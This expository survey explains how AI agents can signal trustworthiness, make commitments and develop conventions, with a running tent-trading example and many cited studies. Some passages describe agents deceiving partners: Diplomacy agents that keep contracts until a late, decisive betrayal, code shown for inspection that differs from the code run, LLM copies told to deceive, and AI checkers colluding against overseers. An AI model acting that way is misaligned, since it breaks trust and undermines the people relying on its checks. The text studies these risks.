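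- **An untrustworthy player** that defects earns an average of 2*s*/3 and nothing later. If it pretends to be trustworthy, it loses an average of *s*/3 and then earns 2/3 by exploiting its partner in the second deal. It therefore defects at once if *s* is above 2/3.

A first deal between two-thirds and twice the size of the second therefore separates trustworthy players from untrustworthy ones. If it is smaller, untrustworthy players benefit from pretending to be trustworthy, and if it is larger, trustworthy players find it too risky to take part.

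For any trust level *t* below 1/2, the same calculation gives a range from 2*t* to 2*t*/(1 − 2*t*). The range is never empty, which fits Kydd's claim that well-meaning states can reassure each other "no matter how mistrustful they are to begin with", but it gets very narrow when trust is low. When *t* is 1/10, the first deal has to be between 0.20 and 0.25 times the size of the second, and two strangers would need to know a lot about each other to choose a size in that range.

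Yoder and Haynes ran this game with 321 people, nearly all undergraduates. As the model predicts, cooperation was stronger evidence of trustworthiness when the first deal was larger. Trustworthy players accounted for less than 60% of first-round cooperation when *s* was 0.2 and nearly 85% when it was 2. Pairs of trustworthy players were most likely to end up cooperating when the first deal was medium-sized, but they did so much less often than the model predicts. When trust started at 1/3, they failed to cooperate in the second deal 60–80% of the time even at medium stakes. Low initial trust was therefore a bigger obstacle for these players than for the rational states in Kydd's model.

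### When a costly signal misfires

All these calculations assume that the receiver knows what the signal costs and what the sender stands to gain. Suppose Alder's agent thinks that being trusted is worth 3 to a cheat, when it is worth 6. The agent will take a flat fee of 5 as proof of honesty and trust only cheats. It can also make the opposite mistake and ignore an expensive audit because it believes Birch got it for free.

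A signal that costs little can be no more believable than a free one. In Quek's survey, small sunk costs were rated slightly lower than free threats, although the difference could have been chance. Fearon had suggested that a half-hearted signal may reveal that the sender lacks the resolve to send a bigger one. *The Truth About Tripwires* (2021) describes how a small American force in South Korea failed to deter the North's attack in 1950. It also argues that enough British troops in Belgium before July 1914 would have deterred Germany and prevented the First World War, but this claim can't be tested.

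A receiver can also read the signal correctly and respond badly. A state that sees its rival arm may conclude that the rival is both determined and dangerous. *Being There*, a study of troop deployments, warns that forces sent abroad to deter enemies and reassure allies may provoke instead. *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* (Trager 2010) notes that states often build arms, change allies or strike first when they come to see another state as hostile. In Trager's model, which allows for such responses, even free diplomatic statements can change what an adversary believes. In trade, if Alder's agent pays to keep a second tent factory on standby, the first factory may lower its price or start looking for another customer. Simulated crises can show how language models handle such signals.

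### What is expensive for software?

People often show that they are serious by putting effort into something, but a language-model agent can write a careful ten-page proposal with almost no effort. Its owner can also run a thousand copies of it or restart one that a partner has caught cheating, so deleting that copy punishes nobody unless the owner loses something too.

Immorlica, Lucier and Slivkins (2024), in *Generative AI as Economic Agents*, show how writing that takes little effort can hurt even the writer. In their example, a professor writes a letter for a student who is equally likely to be strong or typical. A weak letter takes no effort, and a strong letter takes effort worth 4. The professor gains 10 if an employer hires a strong student and 6 if it hires a typical one. The employer gains 1 from a strong student and loses 2 from a typical one.

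In the equilibrium where letters matter, all strong students and half of the typical ones get strong letters. A student with a strong letter is therefore strong with probability 2/3, which makes the employer indifferent between hiring and not hiring. The employer hires students with strong letters two-thirds of the time, so writing one for a typical student brings the professor an expected 6 × 2/3 = 4, equal to its cost.

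Now an AI assistant cuts the cost of a strong letter to 1. If the employer still hired two-thirds of the time, the professor would write strong letters for everyone, so the hiring rate has to fall to 1/6, where a strong letter for a typical student again only breaks even. The professor's average payoff drops from 4/3 to 1/3 because the professor has no way to promise not to use the assistant. Students of both kinds also lose, since the employer hires them only a quarter as often. A strong letter is still right two times out of three, and the employer gains nothing on average in either case. As with the flat fee, the letter would separate the students fully only if it cost between 6 and 10.

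Real employers have also become less responsive to tailored proposals. On Freelancer.com, freelancers bid for short jobs with a price and a written proposal. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) found that before language models spread, a proposal one standard deviation better tailored to the job helped a programmer get hired as much as bidding $26 less, in a market where bids ranged from $30 to $250. Tailoring took effort, and workers who made that effort were more likely to finish the job. After language models spread, employers valued tailoring much less, and it no longer predicted whether the worker would finish. In the paper's simulation of the earlier market without informative proposals, employers hired the ablest fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often.

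*Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) studied the same site when it introduced a one-click tool for writing cover letters in April 2023. The correlation between tailoring and callbacks fell by 52%. It also fell for letters written without the tool, because employers could not tell which letters had used it. Applicants who still tailored their own letters therefore got less credit for doing so.

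A tool that makes writing easier can make signals either less or more informative. Cowgill, Hernandez-Lagos and Wright (2026), in *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, had job candidates and entrepreneurs write pitches with and without ChatGPT. On average, access to ChatGPT raised evaluators' errors in judging expertise by 4–9%, and evaluators asked for more background checks and other costly evidence. But among writers from non-English-speaking countries, ChatGPT helped experts more than non-experts, and evaluators judged this group more accurately. The effect depends on whether the tool narrows or widens the gap between good and bad senders' messages. If two agents run on the same model, their messages may differ little.

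### Signals that keep their price

Deposits still work because the owner loses the money when the program misbehaves. But if ten copies of Birch's agent show the same deposit of 7 to ten partners and cheat them all, Birch gains 60 and loses 7. Each deposit therefore has to cover a single deal. Some person or program also has to decide whether a betrayal took place.

**Computation** avoids the need for a judge. Alder's agent could set a puzzle that takes a lot of computing to solve and very little to check. But the computing is a sunk cost, so like any flat fee, it cannot separate the agents in the one-off example, and it can separate them in the longer relationship only if it costs between 6 and 10. That is hard to guarantee because an owner with idle machines pays less than one who rents them, and computing keeps getting cheaper.

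**A long-held identity** works like a deposit that an agent builds up by trading. In the example with repeated deals, an honest agent's future business is worth 6 after the current deal, and the agent would lose that business by cheating under its own name. On Freelancer.com, Cui and colleagues found that the correlation between callbacks and reputation scores rose by 22% after the letter writer arrived. They warn that this may favour established workers over newcomers. Reputation may also be a poor replacement for what employers lost, since Galdin and Silbert estimate that visible characteristics, including reputation, explained only about 3% of the variation in ability. A record of kept bargains might be better evidence of honesty than of skill, but an owner can sell a trusted name or put a different model behind it.

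**Access for inspection** can be the strongest evidence of the four. Sobel describes games in which each type of sender has a signal that no other type can send. If Birch's agent paid for the factory visit, it can let Alder's agent check the payment with the bank, which a cheat can't do because it has no payment to show. The drawback is that the same records might reveal the most that Birch is willing to pay for tents. Inspecting the agent itself is harder, because Alder has to know that the program it examined is the one that will carry out the deal. The same problem arises when agents commit themselves by showing their code.

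## How messages or open code could replace a mediator

A mediator can help two agents even if it has no power over them and no information they lack. It only has to pick an outcome at random and privately tell each agent its own part.

Suppose a factory has room for one rush order of tents, and Alder's and Birch's agents can each ask for half or all of it. If only one agent asks for all, it gets most of the tents and the other gets what is left. If both ask for all, the factory sells to someone else. Game theorists call this Chicken.

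| Chicken | Birch asks for half | Birch asks for all |
|---|---|---|
| **Alder asks for half** | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| **Alder asks for all** | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

### Advice worth following

Without a mediator, the game has two unequal equilibria, in which one agent asks for all and the other for half. In another equilibrium, each agent asks for half with probability 2/3 and for all otherwise. Both requests then earn about 4.67 on average (6 × 2/3 + 2 × 1/3 for half, and 7 × 2/3 for all). One time in nine, both agents ask for all and get nothing.

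Now let a mediator choose among the other three outcomes, each with probability 1/3. Each agent gets (6 + 2 + 7)/3 = 5 on average if both follow the advice, and neither gains by ignoring it:

- **An agent that hears "all"** knows that the other has heard "half". It gets 7 by obeying and 6 by asking for half.
- **An agent that hears "half"** knows that the other is equally likely to have heard "half" or "all". It gets (6 + 2)/2 = 4 on average by obeying and (7 + 0)/2 = 3.5 by asking for all.

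This arrangement is a **correlated equilibrium**, a concept that Aumann introduced in 1974. *A Simple Adaptive Procedure Leading to Correlated Equilibrium* describes it as an ordinary equilibrium of a game in which each player first receives a private signal that does not affect the payoffs.

The advice has to be private. If the mediator announced that both agents should ask for half, each would ask for all, expecting 7. Public advice can only lead the agents to one of the ordinary equilibria, so the best equal payoff would still be 4.67. With private advice, a mediator could raise the average to at most 5.25, by recommending half to both agents 50% of the time and each lopsided outcome 25% of the time. If it recommended half to both more often, an agent told to ask for half would do better to ask for all.

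### Four agents and a conversation

The agents may not have a mediator they both trust. *Fair Distribution Protocols or How the Players Replace Fortune* (Bárány, 1992) proved that four or more players can replace the mediator through plain conversation, without encryption. Alder's and Birch's agents would need two other agents to help them.

Laclau, Vida and Azacis (2024) set out the steps in *Unmediated communication in games with (in)complete information*. The agents start from a list of possible outcomes. One agent picks an entry and another picks a random reshuffling of the list. Together the two choices determine the outcome, which is random as long as either agent chose at random. No agent knows both choices. The four agents then exchange scrambled pieces of this information until each can work out its own move, learning nothing about the others' moves beyond what its own move implies.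 Two agents send each of these later messages, so if one of them lies, the recipient sees that the copies differ.

The method assumes that every pair of agents has a private channel and that only one agent cheats. The others also need a sensible response to any cheating they detect. Laclau and colleagues have the agents hold eleven versions of the conversation: a main one, six in which a particular pair never talks directly, and four in which a particular agent says nothing. If an agent cheats, the others act on a version that the cheater could not have disrupted, so they do not need to threaten a punishment that would also hurt them. Several agents might still cheat together. The procedure in *Completely Fair SFE and Coalition-Safe Cheap Talk*, by Lepinski, Micali and colleagues, gives such groups no extra power, but it requires physical guarantees about the channels as well as encryption.

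Agents may also have private information, such as the most they would pay. Forges (1990), in *Universal Mechanisms*, constructed a single scheme of conversation that can replace the mediator in any such game with at least four players, whatever outcome the players want. Heller, Solan and Tomala (2012) showed that three players are enough when all of them have the same information throughout the game.

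### Two agents and a shuffled list

Two agents that talk alone without encryption hear the same conversation, so it works like a public announcement, and their best equal payoff in the tent game is still 4.67. Vida and Forges (2011), in *Implementation of Communication Equilibria by Correlated Cheap Talk*, found that two players can do essentially everything a mediator could if they first receive linked private signals, but something has to supply those signals.

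Dodis, Halevi and Rabin (2000), in *A Cryptographic Solution to a Game Theoretic Problem*, use encryption instead. Applied to the tents, their procedure has four main steps:

1. Alder's agent puts the three recommended pairs of moves in random order, encrypts every move separately and sends the list to Birch's agent.
2. Birch's agent picks a pair at random. It re-encrypts Alder's move, so that Alder's agent cannot tell which pair the move came from, and sends it back.
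3. Alder's agent decrypts its move. It then reveals Birch's move in every pair, in the shuffled order, with the random numbers it used to encrypt them.
4. Birch's agent reads its own move from the pair it picked and checks that the encryption matches.

Each agent must also prove that it followed the steps, and the proof must reveal nothing else useful to the other agent. The agents must be able to talk before they play, and neither can have enough computing power to break the encryption.

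Encryption cannot make an agent follow the advice or finish the procedure. Alder's agent learns its move first, so it might break off if the move is "half". Dodis and colleagues therefore have each agent punish the other for cheating by holding the cheater to the lowest payoff possible. If Alder's agent broke off, Birch's agent would ask for all the tents, and Alder's agent would get at most 2, less than the 4 it could expect by carrying on.

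That threat is believable because asking for all is also Birch's best move if it expects Alder's agent to back down. In other games, punishing a cheat may hurt the punisher, who would then rather not do it. Dodis and colleagues concede this and attribute the problem to the definition of equilibrium, which requires only that no one gain by cheating in the first place. Hubáček, Nielsen and Rosen, in *Limits on the Power of Cryptographic Cheap Talk*, proved that in some two-player games no cryptographic procedure can replace the mediator without empty threats. A variant in *Sequential Rationality in Cryptographic Protocols* avoids empty threats for some correlated equilibria.

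### Programs that read each other

Neither a mediator's advice nor a conversation can produce cooperation in a one-off Prisoner's Dilemma such as the inspection bargain. Each agent does better by defecting whatever the other does, so mutual defection is the only correlated equilibrium. To cooperate, the agents have to make binding commitments.

*Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) starts from the fact that a computer program is both a set of instructions and a text other programs can read. Suppose Alder and Birch each submit a program to a shared computer, and each program can read the other before it chooses. Both submit the same rule: "If the other program is identical to this one, cooperate. Otherwise, defect."

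Both programs cooperate, and each firm gets 2. If Birch submits anything else, Alder's program defects and Birch gets at most 1. Neither firm gains by changing its program alone, so the pair is a **program equilibrium**. This works without a second deal or a deposit.

Tennenholtz proved that programs can support any outcome that the players could reach by choosing independently, as long as each player gets at least what it could secure if the others tried to hold its payoff down. In the inspection bargain, that minimum is 1. Open code therefore allows many results besides the fair one. Mutual defection is still an equilibrium, and a deal in which Alder always pays for its inspection and Birch pays only 60% of the time is one too. That deal gives Alder 1.2 and Birch 2.4.

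The matching rule is also fragile. If Birch's programmer adds a space or words the rule differently, both programs defect. In *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) point out that two communities could write slightly different versions of the rule and then defect against each other. To avoid this, the firms would have to agree on the exact text beforehand.

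### Looser tests than an exact match

Later programs test what the other program does, regardless of how it is written. DupocBot, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation", searches for a proof, up to a set length, that the other program will cooperate with it. It cooperates only if it finds one.

Two copies of DupocBot cooperate if the limit on proof length is high enough, even though each needs a proof about the other before cooperating. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) explains this using Löb's theorem, a result in logic. Roughly, if a proof system can show that a statement would be true if it had a proof, then the system can prove the statement. Here the statement is "both programs cooperate". If it had a short enough proof, both programs would find the proof and cooperate, which would make the statement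 true. The system can prove this, so it can also prove that both cooperate.

DupocBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it, because its proof system proves only true statements. But as Cooper and colleagues note, it may be impossible to prove anything useful about a large neural network.

*Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) describes a program that runs the other program and copies its move. Two such programs could simulate each other forever, so each has a small probability of cooperating without running the other. If that probability is 5%, the chain of simulations ends after 20 runs on average, and each program in the chain copies the final program's cooperation. An agent that always defects gets cooperation from this program 5% of the time, so it averages 1.1 in the inspection bargain, well below the 2 it could get by cooperating.

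| Program | Against an exact copy | Against a reworded copy | Against one that always cooperates | Against one that always defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | cooperates | defects | defects | defects |
| DupocBot | cooperates | cooperates | cooperates | defects |
| Simulation | cooperates | cooperates | cooperates | defects 95% of the time |

Firms can use different methods. Oesterheld (2022) showed in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria of the Prisoner's Dilemma* that programs based on proof also cooperate with programs based on simulation.

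Simulation is harder with three or more agents. If each program simulates two others, which simulate two others in turn, the number of simulations can grow without limit. Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving every program the same sequence of random numbers, which determines how deep the simulations go. Their programs can then support nearly every outcome that Tennenholtz's can. Cooper and colleagues also prove that without shared random numbers, simulation cannot achieve this in general.

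Language models can read code too, though less reliably. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) uses them as approximate interpreters of an opponent's program. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) gave models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the strategies' names were hidden and 84% when every name in the code was scrambled. Newer models would probably do better, but their predictions would not carry the guarantee of a proof.

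### Is the code on show the code that runs?

Birch could show Alder the matching program but use a different one to place the orders. Duclaux and colleagues proved that this would undo the benefit of open code. If each player can always swap its program for one that looks the same to the other player but acts differently, programs that make definite choices can reach only the equilibria of the original game. In the inspection bargain, that means mutual defection. Testing the program beforehand helps only if the program cannot distinguish a test from a real deal.

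Tennenholtz's shared computer avoids the problem because it runs the programs the players submitted. The firms then have to trust whoever operates the computer, and Tennenholtz grants that one may view the computer as a mediator. Some processors can sign a statement identifying the program they have loaded, but then the firms have to trust the chip's maker. Neither method is much use if Birch's visible code merely forwards each decision to a language model on Birch's own server, because Alder could confirm that the code is genuine and still learn almost nothing from it. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) adds that revealing source code may be impractical and that different agents may implement commitments in incompatible ways.

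Alder may not need to see everything. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) studies commitments that others can verify afterwards from how the game was played. Since the check comes after the deal, Birch also needs something to lose, such as a deposit or future business. Duclaux and colleagues modelled programs with only partial information about each other. In their Prisoner's Dilemma experiments, greater transparency led to more cooperation. But their partial-information version of DupocBot could be exploited, because the program it faced might not be one of those it had checked.

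### What a transparent agent gives away

Honest disclosure can also hurt the agent that makes it. CupodBot reverses DupocBot's rule by cooperating unless it finds a proof that the other program will defect. Duclaux and colleagues proved that when the two meet, DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout one program produces the other, so they must make opposite moves. DupocBot never cooperates with a defector, so it must be the one that defects. In the inspection bargain, DupocBot would get 3 and CupodBot nothing. An agent with open code is therefore safer if it requires evidence before it cooperates.

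Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner had copies of Kimi K2, a language model, write programs to play against each other. Each copy could read its opponent's previous program. Copies told to deceive exploited honest cooperators only moderately. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a population of honest cooperators was stable, and so was a population of deceivers. In a coin-collecting game on a grid, agents that maximised their own scores displaced both.

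Code may also contain secrets, such as a buyer's price limit. DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, designed programs that reveal private information only under certain conditions, without a third party. People outside the deal may have reason to prefer less openness. Duclaux and colleagues worry that AI systems assigned to check one another could use what they know about each other to collude against the people who rely on the checks.

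### Commitment races

If binding commitments are possible, each agent may hurry to make one first. Suppose Birch's agent irrevocably commits to asking for the whole rush order, and Alder's agent finds out. Alder's best response is to ask for half, so Birch gets 7 and Alder gets 2. Alder's agent has the same reason to hurry, and if both commit before either learns of the other's commitment, both get nothing.

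Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, argues that this pressure could lead AI systems to commit themselves before they have thought it through. Even purely defensive commitments could lead to conflict. In Kokotajlo's example, two AI systems each commit to punishing unfair demands, but they define fairness differently and go to war. Commitments can also make extortion more effective. Hammond and colleagues give the example of ransomware, which works better if the hacker can credibly commit to restoring the victim's data after payment.

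An agent can remove the reward for committing first by sometimes refusing to give way. If Alder's agent yields to a demand for the whole order only 80% of the time, Birch can expect 5.6 from making that demand, compared with 6 if both ask for half. When Alder's agent faces such a demand, this policy lowers its own average payoff from 2 to 1.6. The policy deters Birch only if Birch knows about it before committing, so Alder's agent has to commit early too. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) proposed a solution for superintelligent systems, but its author later reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument.

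Dafoe and colleagues discuss commitments that take effect only when several parties consent. Their example is an agreement among American states to elect the president by national popular vote, which binds its members only once enough states have joined. Nobody can use such an agreement to force terms on a party that has not signed, but any party whose consent is needed can hold out for better terms.

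Agents can also make conflict less damaging. In an example from *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, two countries leave a dispute to representatives who might start a war. The countries tell them not to raise armies, and to treat a conflict without armies as being just as bad as war. The representatives then have the same incentives to bargain as before, but less damage results if bargaining fails. Each country's instructions depend on the other giving matching ones, so each still needs a way to verify what the other has told its representative.

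## Experiments with agents that learn their own messages and conventions

Game theory shows which uses of a message can last, but not how two agents come to share the same use. Computer scientists have studied how this happens with **reinforcement learning**, in which an agent tries actions and repeats the ones that earn a reward. The agents often start with symbols that have no meaning.

### How a symbol gets its meaning

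The simplest case is the **Lewis signalling game**, which the philosopher David Lewis described in *Convention* (1969). Suppose a batch of tents is equally likely to be watertight or leaky. Birch's agent sees which it is and sends one of two symbols, X or Y. Alder's agent sees only the symbol and then accepts or rejects the batch. Both agents earn 1 if Alder's agent accepts a watertight batch or rejects a leaky one, and 0 otherwise.

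The agents can use X for watertight and Y for leaky, or the reverse. Both codes work perfectly, and Lewis called them signalling systems. *Compositional Understanding in Signaling Games* (2025) uses urns to explain how agents can learn one. Birch's agent has an urn for each kind of batch, which starts with one X ball and one Y ball. Alder's agent has an urn for each symbol, which starts with one "accept" ball and one "reject" ball. Each agent draws a ball from the relevant urn, acts on it and puts it back. If they succeed, each adds another ball of the same kind to the urn it used.

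At first they succeed half the time, by luck. If their first success comes with a watertight batch, the symbol X and the choice to accept, each of the two urns they used then has two balls of the successful kind and one of the other. The agents will get the next watertight batch right with probability 2/3 × 2/3 + 1/3 × 1/2, or 61%. They will get a leaky batch right only 42% of the time, because Alder's agent now tends to accept when it receives X. But this tendency also makes Y succeed more often than X for leaky batches, so Y gains more balls there.

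Argiento, Pemantle and colleagues proved in *Learning to Signal* (2009) that with two states and two symbols, this process leads with probability 1 to one of the signalling systems, though which one depends on chance. With three or more states, agents can get stuck with a worse code, such as one that uses the same symbol for two states and two different symbols for a third.

### Bargaining with symbols

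In the Lewis game, both agents are rewarded for the same outcomes. *Emergent Communication through Negotiation* (Cao, Lazaridou and colleagues, 2018) tested agents whose interests partly conflicted. Two neural networks had to divide a pool of peppers, cherries and strawberries, and each was given only its own values for the items. They took turns proposing a division, and either could end the game by accepting the other's last proposal. If they ran out of turns, both got nothing. Cao and colleagues varied the number of turns at random, because a fixed limit let the first agent wait until the end and make a lopsided offer that the other had to accept.

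The agents could also send non-binding strings of symbols. Selfish agents earned the value of their own items, while prosocial agents earned the pair's total. The table shows the share of the best possible total that each kind of pair achieved.

| What the agents could see | Selfish pairs | Prosocial pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Neither symbols nor proposals | 77% | 95% |
| Symbols only | 75% | 99% |
| Symbols and proposals | 87% | 92% |

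Cheap-talk symbols did not help the selfish agents. They mostly repeated a single symbol, and one agent or the other ended up with everything. They learned to compromise when they could see each other's proposals, which became binding once accepted.

The prosocial agents divided the work. The second agent described its values, and the first used them to work out the best split. A separate program could recover 81% of the second agent's values from the messages, compared with 20% by chance. For selfish pairs, it recovered 25%. Cao and colleagues suspect that selfish agents would use symbols more if they remembered earlier games and could punish lies.

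Cao and colleagues also trained one agent against a community of ten, some selfish and some prosocial. Name tags can make cheats accountable, but here they helped a selfish agent tell which members would give way, and it did better against the prosocial ones. In one version with a single prosocial member, the selfish agent's reward against that member rose from 81% to 96% of the maximum when name tags were added.

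Noukhovitch, LaCroix and colleagues (2021) found in *Emergent Communication under Competition* that agents can learn to communicate when their interests are only partly shared, whereas Cao and colleagues concluded that language needs cooperation to emerge. In Noukhovitch's game, the sender and receiver each have a target on a circle, and the receiver picks a point. The angle between the targets measures how far the agents' interests diverge. The agents communicated less as the angle grew, and hardly at all from 120° on. This gradual decline fits Crawford and Sobel's model, in which messages get vaguer as interests diverge.

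When their targets were 120° apart, both agents could still have gained from talking. A random guess misses each target by 90° on average, while a point halfway between them misses each by only 60°. But if the receiver went where the sender wanted, it would miss its own target by 120°, which is worse than guessing. Noukhovitch and colleagues call this manipulation rather than communication, even though the message changes what the receiver does. They also could not reproduce Cao and colleagues' result with free symbols, so the figures in the table above are weaker evidence than they look.

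### Messages that nobody uses

Researchers often test for communication by checking whether an agent's messages predict its actions. *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (Lowe, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) showed that this test can mislead. Two agents played a new game each round, with random payoffs that both could see, and exchanged messages before they moved. Their messages came to predict their next moves, as if they were announcing their plans.

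Lowe and colleagues tested whether listeners used the messages by changing them and checking whether the listener's choice changed too. The message made practically no difference in 89% of games when each player had two possible moves, and in 99.9% when each had eight.

Lowe and colleagues then trained agents while replacing their messages with random ones before delivery. The original messages, which no agent received, still predicted the senders' moves about as well as messages that were delivered intact. The strength of this connection, where 0 means none, was 0.198 with the replacement and 0.202 without it.

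The connection arose because each agent used the same layers of its neural network to choose a move and a message, so whatever inclined it towards a move also affected the message. With separate networks for moves and messages, the figure fell to 0.028. The listeners had little use for the messages because they could predict the other agent's move about equally well from the payoffs. To find out whether Alder's agent relies on messages from Birch's agent, an experimenter would have to alter some of them and see whether Alder's agent acts differently.

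### An adviser that learns

In the experiments above, both agents had to learn at the same time. *The Algorithmic Advantage* (Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen, 2026) lets only the sender learn, which makes the problem simple enough to prove general results. It uses Crawford and Sobel's model, so the tent factory example applies again. The factory's agent knows how many tents Alder can sell, which is one of 21 evenly spaced values, and it has 21 symbols to choose from. For each value, it keeps a running estimate of the payoff from each symbol. It usually sends the symbol with the highest estimate and occasionally sends a random one. Alder's agent knows the factory's current code and orders the average of the values that the symbol might stand for.

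Suppose first that both sides want the same order. The factory's agent can start by sending symbols at random and still learn to be informative. If it happens to send one symbol slightly more often when sales will be low, Alder's agent learns to respond to that symbol with a slightly smaller order. The smaller order helps both sides when sales are low and hurts both when sales are high. The factory's agent therefore learns to send the symbol more often when sales will be low and less often when they will be high, and Alder's agent responds to it more strongly. In theory, meaningless messages are also an equilibrium, but this kind of learning moves the agents away from it.

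Calvano and colleagues proved that any code the algorithm settles on achieves at least 98% of the possible gain from communication in this baseline. This minimum approaches 100% as the number of values grows. In the worst such code, the middle value has its own symbol, and the values on either side share symbols in groups of one, two, three and four, with the largest groups at the ends. In 1,000 simulated runs that started with random messages, the algorithm achieved between 98.0% and 99.5% of the possible gain.

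No run reached 100%, even when the algorithm started with a perfect code. Because the factory's agent sometimes sends a symbol at random, Alder's agent responds to the symbol for very high sales by ordering a little less than that value. The factory's agent learns to exaggerate to make up for this, and several of the highest values end up sharing a symbol. The same happens with the lowest values. When Calvano and colleagues had the algorithm reduce its random trials very slowly, it nearly always found the perfect code.

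Suppose the factory wants larger orders than Alder does. Calvano and colleagues proved that, unless this bias is tiny, the algorithm cannot settle on any equilibrium of the game, so the factory's agent keeps changing its code. They simulated how the code changes with biases of 0.1 and 0.2. The agent grouped the highest values under one or more shared symbols and kept shifting its code for the rest. It learned to report each value with the symbol for a slightly higher one, and Alder's agent lowered its orders in response. The symbol for the lowest value fell out of use except in random trials, so Alder's agent came to treat it as a sign of average sales. The factory's agent then began to use it for values near the middle, and the cycle continued.

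At any moment, most symbols still revealed a lot about sales. Both sides earned more on average than in the best equilibrium of the same game, even though the factory's agent was always trying to inflate its reports. In this case, reducing the random trials more slowly eventually made the factory worse off, so a designer who doesn't know whether interests are aligned can't tell which pace is better.

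Alder's agent benefits from the shifting code only because it always knows the current version. Calvano and colleagues report similar results for a receiver that has to learn the code, provided it learns faster than the sender. They expect a slower receiver might get less information or none, because it would be responding to an outdated code. Their receiver is also short-sighted and never tries to teach the sender to stop exaggerating.

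The sender is a very simple learning algorithm that keeps a separate estimate for every combination of value and symbol. The 98% guarantee does not extend to language models, which start out with words that already have meanings and often talk to partners whose habits they don't know.

### Broken agreements in Diplomacy

Two agents may understand an agreement perfectly and still break it. *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods for the board game of Diplomacy* (Kramár, Eccles and colleagues, 2022) studies this problem in Diplomacy, a game in which seven players compete for territory in Europe. Players negotiate before each turn and then all move at once. An army often needs another player's support to advance, so allies do well, but the rules do not enforce agreements.

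Kramár and colleagues took agents that had learned to play without communicating and gave them a fixed format for contracts about the next turn. The agents chose contracts by simulating how the game might go under each one. When contracts were binding, agents that negotiated won up to 2.49 times as often as agents that did not communicate.

The researchers then let some agents break their contracts. The more sophisticated cheats assumed their partner would keep its side of the deal and chose their best move accordingly. They won two to three times as often as honest negotiators.

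Honest agents could defend themselves by refusing to negotiate with a cheat for the rest of the game, but punishing the cheat worked better. Agents that punished gave equal weight to lowering the cheat's chances of winning and raising their own. When most players did this, the cheats won less often than the punishers.

Kramár and colleagues tuned a cheating agent to play against six punishers. It kept its contracts until the gain from breaking one was large enough and the other players were too weak to retaliate effectively. The best versions kept 99.7–99.8% of their contracts and won only 1.0–1.7% more often than the punishers. They cheated late in the game. In one version of the experiment, the first breach came at turn 82 on average, in games that averaged 101 turns, and the cheating agent won 53% of those games.

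Such an agent would be dangerous to rely on despite an excellent record, because it keeps its word except when breaking it is likely to win the game. The timing fits the theory of repeated games, in which cooperation is hardest to sustain near a known end. Kramár and colleagues suggest that repeated games against the same opponents might strengthen the incentive to cooperate. For Alder's agent, the hundred small bargains that Birch kept are weak evidence that Birch will keep a very large one, especially if it may be the last.

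An agent that uses moves to punish a cheat has fewer left for winning, so agents that were free to learn might stop punishing or start cheating themselves. Kramár and colleagues built the punishment rule into their agents, so their work doesn't show whether agents would adopt one on their own.

### Partners and strangers

Agents that have learned a code together may be unable to use it with anyone else. In the Lewis game, some pairs learn that X means watertight and others learn the reverse. If Birch's agent meets a partner from a pair with the opposite code, the partner will misread every message. With eight states and eight symbols, there are 40,320 perfect codes. If a sender and a receiver come from different pairs, and each pair's code is picked at random from these, the receiver will understand one message in eight on average, no better than guessing.

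Agents that learn to communicate with the same partner may still not develop a shared code. In Cao and colleagues' community experiment, five prosocial agents did so, and the correlations between their ways of using symbols were low, from −0.23 to 0.27.

The card game Hanabi made this problem well known among AI researchers. Players work as a team and can see everyone's cards except their own. Hints are limited, so good teams develop conventions that let a hint convey more than its literal meaning. *The Hanabi Challenge* (Bard, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) proposed using the game to test how well agents play with partners they learned with and with unfamiliar ones. An agent could do well with familiar partners but badly with new ones, because a hint that meant "play this card" to its own team might mean "keep it" to another.

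Having an obvious symbol for each value can help agents converge on the same code. Calvano and colleagues ran simulations with such symbols in which either some receivers took messages literally or the sender received a slightly lower reward for using a different symbol. The algorithm then learned the obvious code.

### Conventions among language models

Language models already share most of their vocabulary, but they may still have to settle on one of several equally good options. *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025) tested whether they can do so without central control. In each round, two agents drawn at random chose a word from a short list. They gained if their choices matched and lost otherwise. Each agent could remember its past rounds but could not see the whole population's choices. Populations still came to agree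 on a single word.

The populations could also be strongly biased towards particular words even when the individual agents were not. According to *Unmasking conversational bias in AI multiagent systems*, they could even agree on words that single agents were unlikely to choose. One possible reason is that agents react slightly unevenly to a mismatch, which a test of their first choice would not detect. Alder could therefore test its agent thoroughly in isolation and still not know which conventions it would pick up from hundreds of others.

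Ashery and colleagues also found that a committed minority that always uses its own word can get the rest of the population to adopt it. Under the theory they were testing, such a group succeeds once it reaches a critical size. They cite experiments in which people changed their convention when the minority reached about 25%, and studies of real societies that put the critical size anywhere from 0.3% to 40%. Among AI agents, one owner could create such a minority cheaply by running many copies of the same program.

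In *From Signals to Structure*, Talebirad, Redman and colleagues (2026) examined how memory affects the codes that language models invent. Two copies of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini played 200 rounds of a signalling game with eight objects, such as a small red circle. In each round, both agents saw four of the objects, and the sender described one of them with a short string of letters. The receiver guessed which object it was, with a 25% chance of being right by luck, and then both learned the answer. All the agents could see the last 20 rounds. Some also kept a private notebook of up to 150 words, which they rewrote every round.

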